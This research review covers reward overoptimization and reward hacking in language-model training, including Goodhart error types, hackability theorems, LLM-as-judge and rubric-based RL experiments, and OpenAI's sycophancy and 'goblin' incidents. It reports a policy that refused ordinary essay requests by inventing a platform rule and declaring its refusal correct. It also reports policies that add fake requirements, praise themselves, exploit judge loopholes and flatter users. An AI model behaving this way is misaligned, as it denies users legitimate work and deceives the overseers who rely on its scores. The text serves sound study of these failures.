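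Causal error can arise even on answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. A reward model that favors length is right about most answers that people write, because longer answers usually contain more information, and even the longest of several ordinary answers tends to be informative. A policy that learns to pad its answers makes them longer without making them more informative. In Manheim and Garrabrant's bluntest example, a teacher changes the grades, which improves the measure without any learning. Gao and colleagues expected causal error to affect their curves much as regressional error does, wasting optimization effort without causing quality to collapse.

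The standard illustration of adversarial error is the possibly apocryphal story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The breeders needed only an incentive, not hostility toward the officials. A proxy reward is a similar incentive, so a policy can produce the same effect without a hidden goal. A policy that reasons about what its grader rewards could also do this deliberately.

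### Rare, enormous errors

The regressional formula assumed that the error was normal. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption matters a great deal. They call an error heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every $a > 0$, as it does under a power law. Normal errors are light-tailed.

Take a power law in which the chance of an error above $t$ is $t^{-2}$. Under the starting policy, an error above one million then has a probability of $10^{-12}$. Now consider a policy that gives such a response once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward is higher by at least $0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000$. Its divergence from the starting policy is only

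$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx 0.001 \times \log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} = 0.001 \times \log 10^{9} \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

The new policy makes these responses a billion times more likely, but the KL divergence takes the logarithm of that factor, about 21, and weights it by how often the responses occur, one time in a thousand. The result is only about 0.02 nats. The extra reward can come entirely from error, with no gain in quality. Larger errors require even less divergence. If one response in a million has an error above one billion, the policy gains the same 1,000 points with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. A KL penalty can't prevent this at any strength, because some policy always gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

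Thinner tails give very different results. The table assumes that quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of the error. The last column shows the limit when selection keeps only responses scoring above a threshold and that threshold rises indefinitely.

| Error | Largest rise in average error for 0.02 nats | Nats needed to raise it by 1,000 | Average quality as the bar rises |
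|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, $t^{-2}$ | No limit | As few as one likes | Returns to the starting average |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.21 | 993 | Levels off 1 above it |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.20 | 500,000 | Keeps rising |

The normal row comes from applying the bound of Aouad and colleagues, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ for a divergence of $K$ nats, to the error instead of quality. The last column depends on the most likely explanation of a very high score. If quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high score usually comes from high quality and a favorable error together. If the error follows a power law, the score is far more likely to come from one enormous error, which is no evidence of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that when the error's power-law tail is thicker than the goal's, the measure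 and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

Even when errors follow a power law, quality only falls back to its starting level. If errors are independent of quality, a better response is always at least as likely as a worse one to score above the threshold, so the selected responses can't be worse on average than the original ones. For quality to drop below its starting level under this kind of selection, errors have to raise the scores of bad responses more than those of good ones.

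### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and raise average reward by about 0.02.

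This is fairly good evidence against the extreme case for these two models, although 16,000 samples can't reveal errors that occur once in a trillion responses. Training could miss such errors too, because reinforcement learning reinforces what the policy samples. It would probably find a one-in-a-trillion response only if more common responses with smaller errors led toward it. Kwa and colleagues also note that their low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may not produce one of them.

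Bounding the score rules out the extreme case. On a scale from 0 to 10, changing one response in a thousand can raise the average by at most 0.01. But if true rewards have a heavy tail, as a trader's profits do, clipping them hides the size of the gains and losses that matter most.

These findings don't explain why quality fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, since it should keep rising when errors are independent of quality and have tails as thin as a normal distribution's. Kwa and colleagues hypothesize that the errors aren't independent, because responses that a reward model greatly overrates may have features that make them worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might instead have heavier tails than the open ones.

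Kwa and colleagues also show that a grader can be right on average at every level of quality and still stop being useful at the highest scores, if its error depends even a little on quality. Let quality be normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let the grader be exactly right about every response more than 1 point from average, and let its error on the others be normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. This error has no heavy tail. But a score of 10 almost always belongs to a mediocre response with a large error, because responses of quality 10 are rarer by many orders of magnitude. As the minimum score for selecting a response rises, the average quality of the selected responses therefore stops improving. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but the correct limit is 1, because the better mediocre responses need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score.

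### What can be proved about any imperfect reward

Some researchers have asked whether a proxy could be safe to optimize without any assumption about tails. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ under reward function $i$. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no plan scores higher on it while being worse for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

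"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. It proves that, if every probabilistic policy is available, this holds only when the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Average reward is a weighted sum of probabilities, so each non-constant reward has a direction in the space of policies along which it increases. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

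The standard for an unhackable proxy is strict, and a grader can fail it even if it ranks every response correctly. Suppose that responses A, B and C have qualities 2, 1 and 0, and that a grader scores them 3, 1 and 0. If a policy switches from always giving B to giving A 40% of the time and C otherwise, its average score rises from 1 to 1.2 while its average quality falls from 1 to 0.8. The grader is therefore hackable, although a policy that fully optimized its score would always give A, the best response. The theorem shows that no useful proxy is safe for every possible change of policy, but it doesn't show whether training would make the harmful changes. Skalse and colleagues say that their conservative definition weakens their conclusion.

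The theorem assumes that policies can vary freely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this as a requirement that the available policies include an open set, meaning some policy together with every small variation on it. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so it can't adjust each probability separately, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. For finite sets of policies, unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward nearly always exist, but the proof gives developers no practical way to find one for a language model.

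*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that is closer to developers' concerns. The proxy must correlate with true reward under a base policy, and the optimized policy must earn less true reward than that base policy. By this definition, a policy just past the peak of the curve isn't hacking yet, because it still does better than the base policy.

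Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why quality often rises before it falls. Suppose that a policy starts by giving three responses equally often:

| Response | Proxy reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The possible policies form a triangle with one response at each corner, and the policy starts in the middle. The steepest way to raise the proxy reward is to shift probability away from C, mostly to A but also to B. When C's probability reaches zero, A is at 53% and B at 47%, and average quality has risen from 0.33 to 0.47. The policy is now on an edge of the triangle, where the only way left to raise the proxy reward is to replace B with A, and quality falls to zero. Quality rises at first because C is bad by both measures, then falls because A has the higher proxy reward but B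 has the higher quality.

With many states and actions, the triangle becomes a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions, and the same argument holds. Karwowski and colleagues tested proxies that blended two random reward functions in small artificial environments such as grid mazes. Quality rose and then fell in 19.3% of the tests. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

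They also derive an early-stopping rule. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true one is at most $\theta$, training is safe while the proxy reward gained per unit of distance stays above $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the example, the angle is 65°, so the threshold is 0.71. The gain is 0.78 at first and 0.07 along the edge, so the rule stops the policy at the turn. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

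The geometry holds for language models as well as the small environments, because average reward is linear in both. Applying the rule to language models would be much harder, since someone has to supply the angle $\theta$. That angle depends on every response the policy could give, including those nobody has judged, so accuracy on labeled comparisons doesn't determine it.

### Arguments from limited information and limited evaluation

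Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much developers would have to tell a very capable agent to make it safe. The agent knows its environment and fully optimizes a fixed proxy $\hat r$ that scores only outcomes. True reward $r^*$ is independent from one outcome to the next, and has no bearing on which outcomes the agent can reach. If the agent's average true reward is to reach a safety threshold $v$, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

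$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(b)\big)$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(v)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $v$. The number $b$ is slightly above the average true reward that an agent would get by optimizing an arbitrary objective, and $p$ is the chance that an informed agent could bring about a given outcome, maximized over outcomes. The divergence measures roughly how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unreachable, so the proxy has to identify many of them.

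With $v = 0.5$, $b = 0.001$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the bound is about 4 million bits. A comparison provides at most one bit, so getting this much information from comparisons alone would take at least that many, far more than the 90,000 or so that Gao and colleagues used, but not an impractical number. Information about human preferences that the reward model learned in pretraining also counts toward the bound. The requirement becomes impractical only with more extreme values. Marklund and colleagues argue for such values for an agent that maintains an enterprise's software, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

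The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that rewards are independent, which clearly fails for language. If a verdict on one response gave no information about others, no reward model could predict new comparisons better than chance. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, with no generalization between groups. They argue that the bound stays just as large if similar outcomes are equally attainable. But a broad group such as "the power grid runs much as before" seems easy to reach in one form or another, and then $p$ is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The theorem also assumes a fixed proxy and complete optimization. Marklund and colleagues prove that with limited optimization even a little information can produce an improvement, and they propose learning preferences continuously as a remedy. Their result is therefore a warning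 about frozen graders and applies much less to graders that developers keep repairing.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among $N$ dimensions of quality, only $K$ of which are covered by the evaluation. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation misses, and so falls short of the best result that the same total effort could achieve.

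Suppose two dimensions are equally important, quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort budget is 1. An even split gives a total quality of 1.41. If evaluation covers only one dimension and doubles that dimension's weight for the agent, the agent spends 80% of its effort there and reaches 1.34, a loss of 5%. If the agent optimizes only for the evaluation, it reaches 1.00. With twice the budget, the agent in the 80% case reaches 1.90, which is below the new ideal of 2.00 but above the 1.41 that was the best possible with the original budget. So the theorem shows that quality falls short of the ideal, but quality can still rise as agents improve. It falls only if training shifts effort toward the measured dimensions faster than it makes the agent more capable.

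The result holds only if effort in one dimension doesn't improve the others, which is at best partly true for language models. A policy that learns to check its facts where graders can catch mistakes may also check them elsewhere, but how often this happens has to be measured.

Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse, because pairs of tools can interact. If every pair adds a dimension, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluation that covers 5 dimensions per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100. The argument assumes that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, and that each dimension costs a fixed minimum to cover. The second assumption is doubtful for an AI grader that can read a whole transcript and judge combinations nobody prepared it for.

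### When strong optimization is safe

Unlimited optimization is safe if the grader's error is small on every response the policy could give. If the score is never off by more than $\delta$, the policy with the highest proxy reward is at most $2\delta$ worse than the best policy, because the grader can underrate the best policy by at most $\delta$ and overrate the other by at most $\delta$. This holds even for an adversarial policy, provided it can't alter the grader. But this guarantee requires a bound on the worst error, and tests on sampled responses measure only typical errors.

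Best-of-n selection requires only the weaker condition that average quality rises with the score, including among the highest scores. The grader can badly misjudge individual responses as long as higher-scoring groups are better on average. Developers can check this by having people judge samples from each score range. Because the condition must hold at the top, they also have a reason to write rubrics that separate excellent responses from good ones. Reinforcement learning requires more because it can favor some responses over others with the same score, and because the relationship must also hold for any new responses that training makes common.

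Developers can also limit the optimization. If the error's tail is no thicker than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then no policy within $K$ nats of the reference policy can raise the average error by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, whether or not errors depend on quality. Any gain in proxy reward beyond that must be a gain in quality. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $K = 2$, the error can account for at most 1 point, so a gain of 1.6 points includes at least 0.6 points of quality. At 50 nats, the error could account for 5 points, so the bound is probably too loose to be useful.

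This guarantee covers every policy within the budget, no matter how well it searches. But $\sigma$ and the shape of the tail describe the grader's errors on the starting policy's responses. A more capable starting policy may far more often give responses that the grader scores too high, so developers would have to measure the tail again for each new model.

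## When language models grade language models

Most of the results so far concern reward models. Researchers now also train policies against AI graders, usually called judges, on open-ended work such as medical advice and creative writing. A judge can follow a rubric and reason before it gives a verdict, so it might make fewer of the errors that policies learn to exploit.

### From rubric to update

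A round of training starts with a prompt and a rubric for that prompt, often written by another language model. Each criterion $k$ in the rubric has a weight $w_k$. The policy writes several answers, and the judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A programmed check is the special case with a single criterion, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out.

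The most common way to update the policy is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable.

For a prompt that describes a patient's symptoms, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, suggest high weights for naming the right diagnosis and recognizing an emergency, and a low weight for mentioning the usual treatment. With weights of 3, 3 and 1, four invented answers might fare like this:

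| Answer | Diagnosis (3) | Emergency (3) | Treatment (1) | Reward | Relative to group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 0.86 | +0.64 |
| C | yes | no | no | 0.43 | −0.45 |
| D | no | no | yes | 0.14 | −1.18 |

Now suppose D advises seeing a doctor if the pain gets worse, and the judge wrongly counts this as recognizing an emergency. D's reward rises to 0.57 and its relative score to −0.55, while C's relative score drops to −1.10. Because of this one error, training discourages C, which has the right diagnosis, twice as strongly as D, which doesn't.

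Rubrics were meant to fix several weaknesses of ordinary reward models. They list the grading criteria, so an answer shouldn't gain from features the criteria don't mention, such as length or a confident tone. Zhang and colleagues describe rubric rewards as easier to interpret and harder to game. When a policy finds a loophole, developers can read the grader's verdicts and rewrite the criterion without collecting new comparisons. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable graders, cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies.

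### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges stay more accurate under optimization if they reason before scoring. They followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues but used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. Reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning to reach the same score. Each judge supplied the reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

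With non-reasoning judges, gold scores followed the familiar curve, rising and then collapsing, while most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against. Larger judges delayed the collapse, but neither a 14-billion-parameter judge nor a KL penalty prevented it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

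The researchers read about 100 outputs of a Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the policy had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, claiming that platform rules forbade essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, added a note that the refusal was correct, and made up a rule banning exactly this request. The gold judge considered giving this output a 9. The policy used the same strategy consistently across these outputs. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against the strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

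The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's "hard prompts", but a policy trained on a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86.2% on them. That policy had learned to add requirements the user never made, which its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting policy.

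A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers gave almost no warning of what would happen in training (100 would be perfect agreement):

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rises |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 8B, reasons without having imitated | 86.0 | Falls |
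| 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rises |

Imitation alone did not keep gold scores from declining. They declined with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that had learned to reason in the same way, and with an 8-billion-parameter judge whose reasoning averaged 43 tokens (word fragments) instead of 982.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential. That reasoning may have taught the smaller judges to evaluate answers better, but the made-up policies suggest that they also learned the gold judge's blind spots, so it overrated the same answers they did. If so, imitating the gold judge narrowed the prediction gap, and the policy exploited the labeling gap instead.

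### Wrong verdicts and incomplete rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that rubric rewards can fail. In a verifier failure, the judge credits an answer with meeting a criterion that it doesn't meet. In a rubric-design limitation, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important.

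One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with rewards from either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, or the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as rewards. The panel's models come from three developers, one of which, OpenAI, also made both training judges.

Every 25 steps, the researchers measured verifier failure by taking the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and computing the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, and the judge's reward kept climbing while the panel's leveled off. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward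 trend, and the judge's and panel's rewards rose together.

For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions with the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies earned more reward from the panel, so their answers were better overall, even though this share grew just as fast.

The difference between the judges also appeared on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained on the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained on the strong judge kept almost all of its gain.

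The panel's own errors limit how precise these figures can be. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, no worse than the panel, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. So when the strong judge and the panel disagreed, the panel may often have been wrong. The evidence for the weak judge's rising error rate is much stronger than the evidence for the strong judge's remaining errors.

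Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36% of them, the answer met only some parts of the requirement. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Because the two judges err in similar ways, a second judge may not catch the first one's mistakes.

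They also found a warning sign that requires no panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end.

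Even with the strong judge, the rubrics themselves had limits. The three models on the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they compared them without a rubric. On a 7-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

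The design of the rubrics is a likely reason. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the requirements to include something, up from 27.6%, but did slightly worse at avoiding faults. Its answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims. Effort also shifts toward measured dimensions in Wang and Huang's model, but here quality fell outright, at least by the judges' overall score.

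However, the 78.4% partly reflects how the researchers defined quality. In the comparison without a rubric, they told the judges to pay special attention to false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which is a sensible standard for medical advice. Training with a better judge, gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o-mini, reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

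### Planting a bias to see when a policy finds it

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows all of the judge's biases or when the policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting biases themselves. In their setup, called CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric and another only checks for a chosen feature. The policy's reward is

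$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The researchers record both parts, so they can see when the policy starts collecting the bonus instead of improving its answers.

Qwen3-4B was trained on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and on HealthBench, with four planted preferences: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations of dataset and preference. It never discovered the preference for blessing phrases on VerInstruct or for the fixed format on HealthBench, probably because it rarely produced them there.

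| Task | Planted preference | Onset of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones. Features that were more common in good answers were exploited early, apparently because training reinforced them together with the good answers. There were only six runs, but the order is the same within each task. The first flaws a developer sees are therefore likely to be ones that look like part of good work.

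Hacking reduced the benefit of training but didn't always cancel it. On HealthBench, training on the clean reward raised the original model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for particular words still raised it to 44.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The damage may not show up on other tests. The self-praising policy from VerInstruct beat the cleanly trained one on Arena-Hard, 10.5 to 8.5, although it was far worse at following instructions.

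The researchers also built an AI agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It saw the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It detected all six cases and identified when each began to within 20 steps on average. All six runs contained hacking, so the test couldn't measure the agent's false alarm rate.

A planted bonus is a much simpler target than a real judge's mistakes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied flaws that judges already had. Some judges that compare a mathematical answer with a reference solution accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as correct. The researchers predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. If 1% of answers show the pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, a training step with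 256 answers rewards the pattern about 1.5 times. The researchers added such patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data at various rates. The product correctly predicted the first flaw exploited in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation followed, while the judge's error rate alone did so in 6.

A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs, while one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. Without the added patterns, only 19 of 174,760 answers from the starting policy contained any of them, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. A flaw may therefore do no harm for a long time if the policy almost never produces answers that trigger it.

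Exploitation occurred only on hard problems because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If the judge accepts one worthless answer in a group of eight and rejects the other seven, that answer's relative score is about 2.5. If the judge also accepts six correct answers, the worthless answer's score drops to about 0.35. Training therefore reinforces a trick most strongly on problems the policy can't yet solve.

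### Rubrics that separate excellent from great

The best evidence for rubrics comes from *Chasing the Tail*, which targeted errors among the highest-scoring answers. Zhang and colleagues start with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt alone. They use it to score a pool of strong answers from other models, show GPT-4.1 the top two, have it add or refine criteria that tell them apart, and then repeat. In one medical case, two answers tied until the new rubric required a statement that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them included.

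They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting rewards and compared it with Qwen3-8B, a stronger finished model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the "good" answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the "great" ones, while the diverse pool included answers from more models. The last column shows how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two strong answers was better, counting ties as errors.

| Rubric refined with | Win rate, health | HealthBench score | Win rate, finance | Accuracy on strong answers |
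|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first draft) | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 47.9% |

Changing only the rubric produced these large gains. In longer runs, policies trained on the first draft of the rubric, or on one refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. With the best rubrics, win rates and benchmark scores held up much longer, but overoptimization still appeared late in training. Even the best rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the pairs of strong answers, so rubrics could still improve a lot.

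GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this design so that differences between the rubric writer and the judge wouldn't confound the results, but it also keeps GPT-4.1's own blind spots from showing up in the win rates. The gains on HealthBench are more independent evidence because physicians wrote its criteria. However, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76% of HealthBench's weight also rewards answers for containing something. The most common refinement in *Chasing the Tail* was to demand an explicit statement or justification (16.7% of changes), while new penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6%. Rubrics refined this way might therefore rank strong answers more accurately but still favor long, crowded ones.

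### Two failures in ChatGPT

OpenAI has described two cases in which flawed rewards affected models in public use. In late April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training combined many reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

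This can happen without any single signal getting worse. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering one 0.5 points higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, the honest answer leads by 0.22 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02 points, and training begins to favor it.

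Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update on the strength of the positive results. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday. The quick repair supports the view that developers notice exploitation and fix it, although in this case they noticed only after release. The misleading signal also came from people, not from an AI grader. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, so even a grader that predicted users' ratings perfectly would have rewarded flattery.

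The other case took months to trace. After releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The word became even more common in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as ChatGPT's other responses.

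The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate without that personality. OpenAI also found many of these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favors a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, and those answers become training data that make the tic more frequent. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI had to suppress the model's mentions of goblins with an instruction in its coding tool, Codex.

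This error was harmless and easy to measure once someone thought to count a word, but it still carried over into the next model. Even if each generation of models supplies better graders for its successor, it can also pass on errors it learned from a faulty reward. A preference for weak but confident arguments could spread in the same way, and it would be harder to detect because there would be no single word to count.

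### What a gold judge can prove

Most of these experiments use another language model as the gold standard. Each judge's score is still quality $X$ plus error, as before, but the error now has a part $C$ that both judges share and a part specific to each judge, $Z$ for the training judge and $Z'$ for the gold judge. The training judge's score is then $S = X + C + Z$, and the gold judge's is $G = X + C + Z'$. If the policy raises $S$ by exploiting $Z$, the gold score does not rise with it, and the researchers can see the problem. If the policy exploits $C$, both scores rise and the training looks successful.

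Suppose all the terms are independent and normal, with variance 1 for quality and 0.25 for each error. By the formula for regressional error, an answer that the training judge scores 3 points above average is on average 2 points better in quality, with 0.5 points of shared error and 0.5 points of the judge's own error. The gold judge scores it 2.5 points above average, overstating the improvement by a quarter. Under heavier optimization, shared error can account for the entire gain, as it did when the Llama policy refused to write essays.

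A gold score that falls while the training score rises is therefore good evidence of hacking, but a rising gold score is weaker evidence of quality. In one experiment, gpt-oss-120b was the gold judge and failed to detect the made-up policies. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same model as their strong training judge, and its wrong credits did not increase. A judge that marks separate criteria may well be harder to exploit than one that gives a single overall score. But the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues lasted about 475 steps, while the policies being trained in the other experiment took 700 to 1,000 steps to improve sharply. The training settings differed, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but a longer run would be a fairer test.

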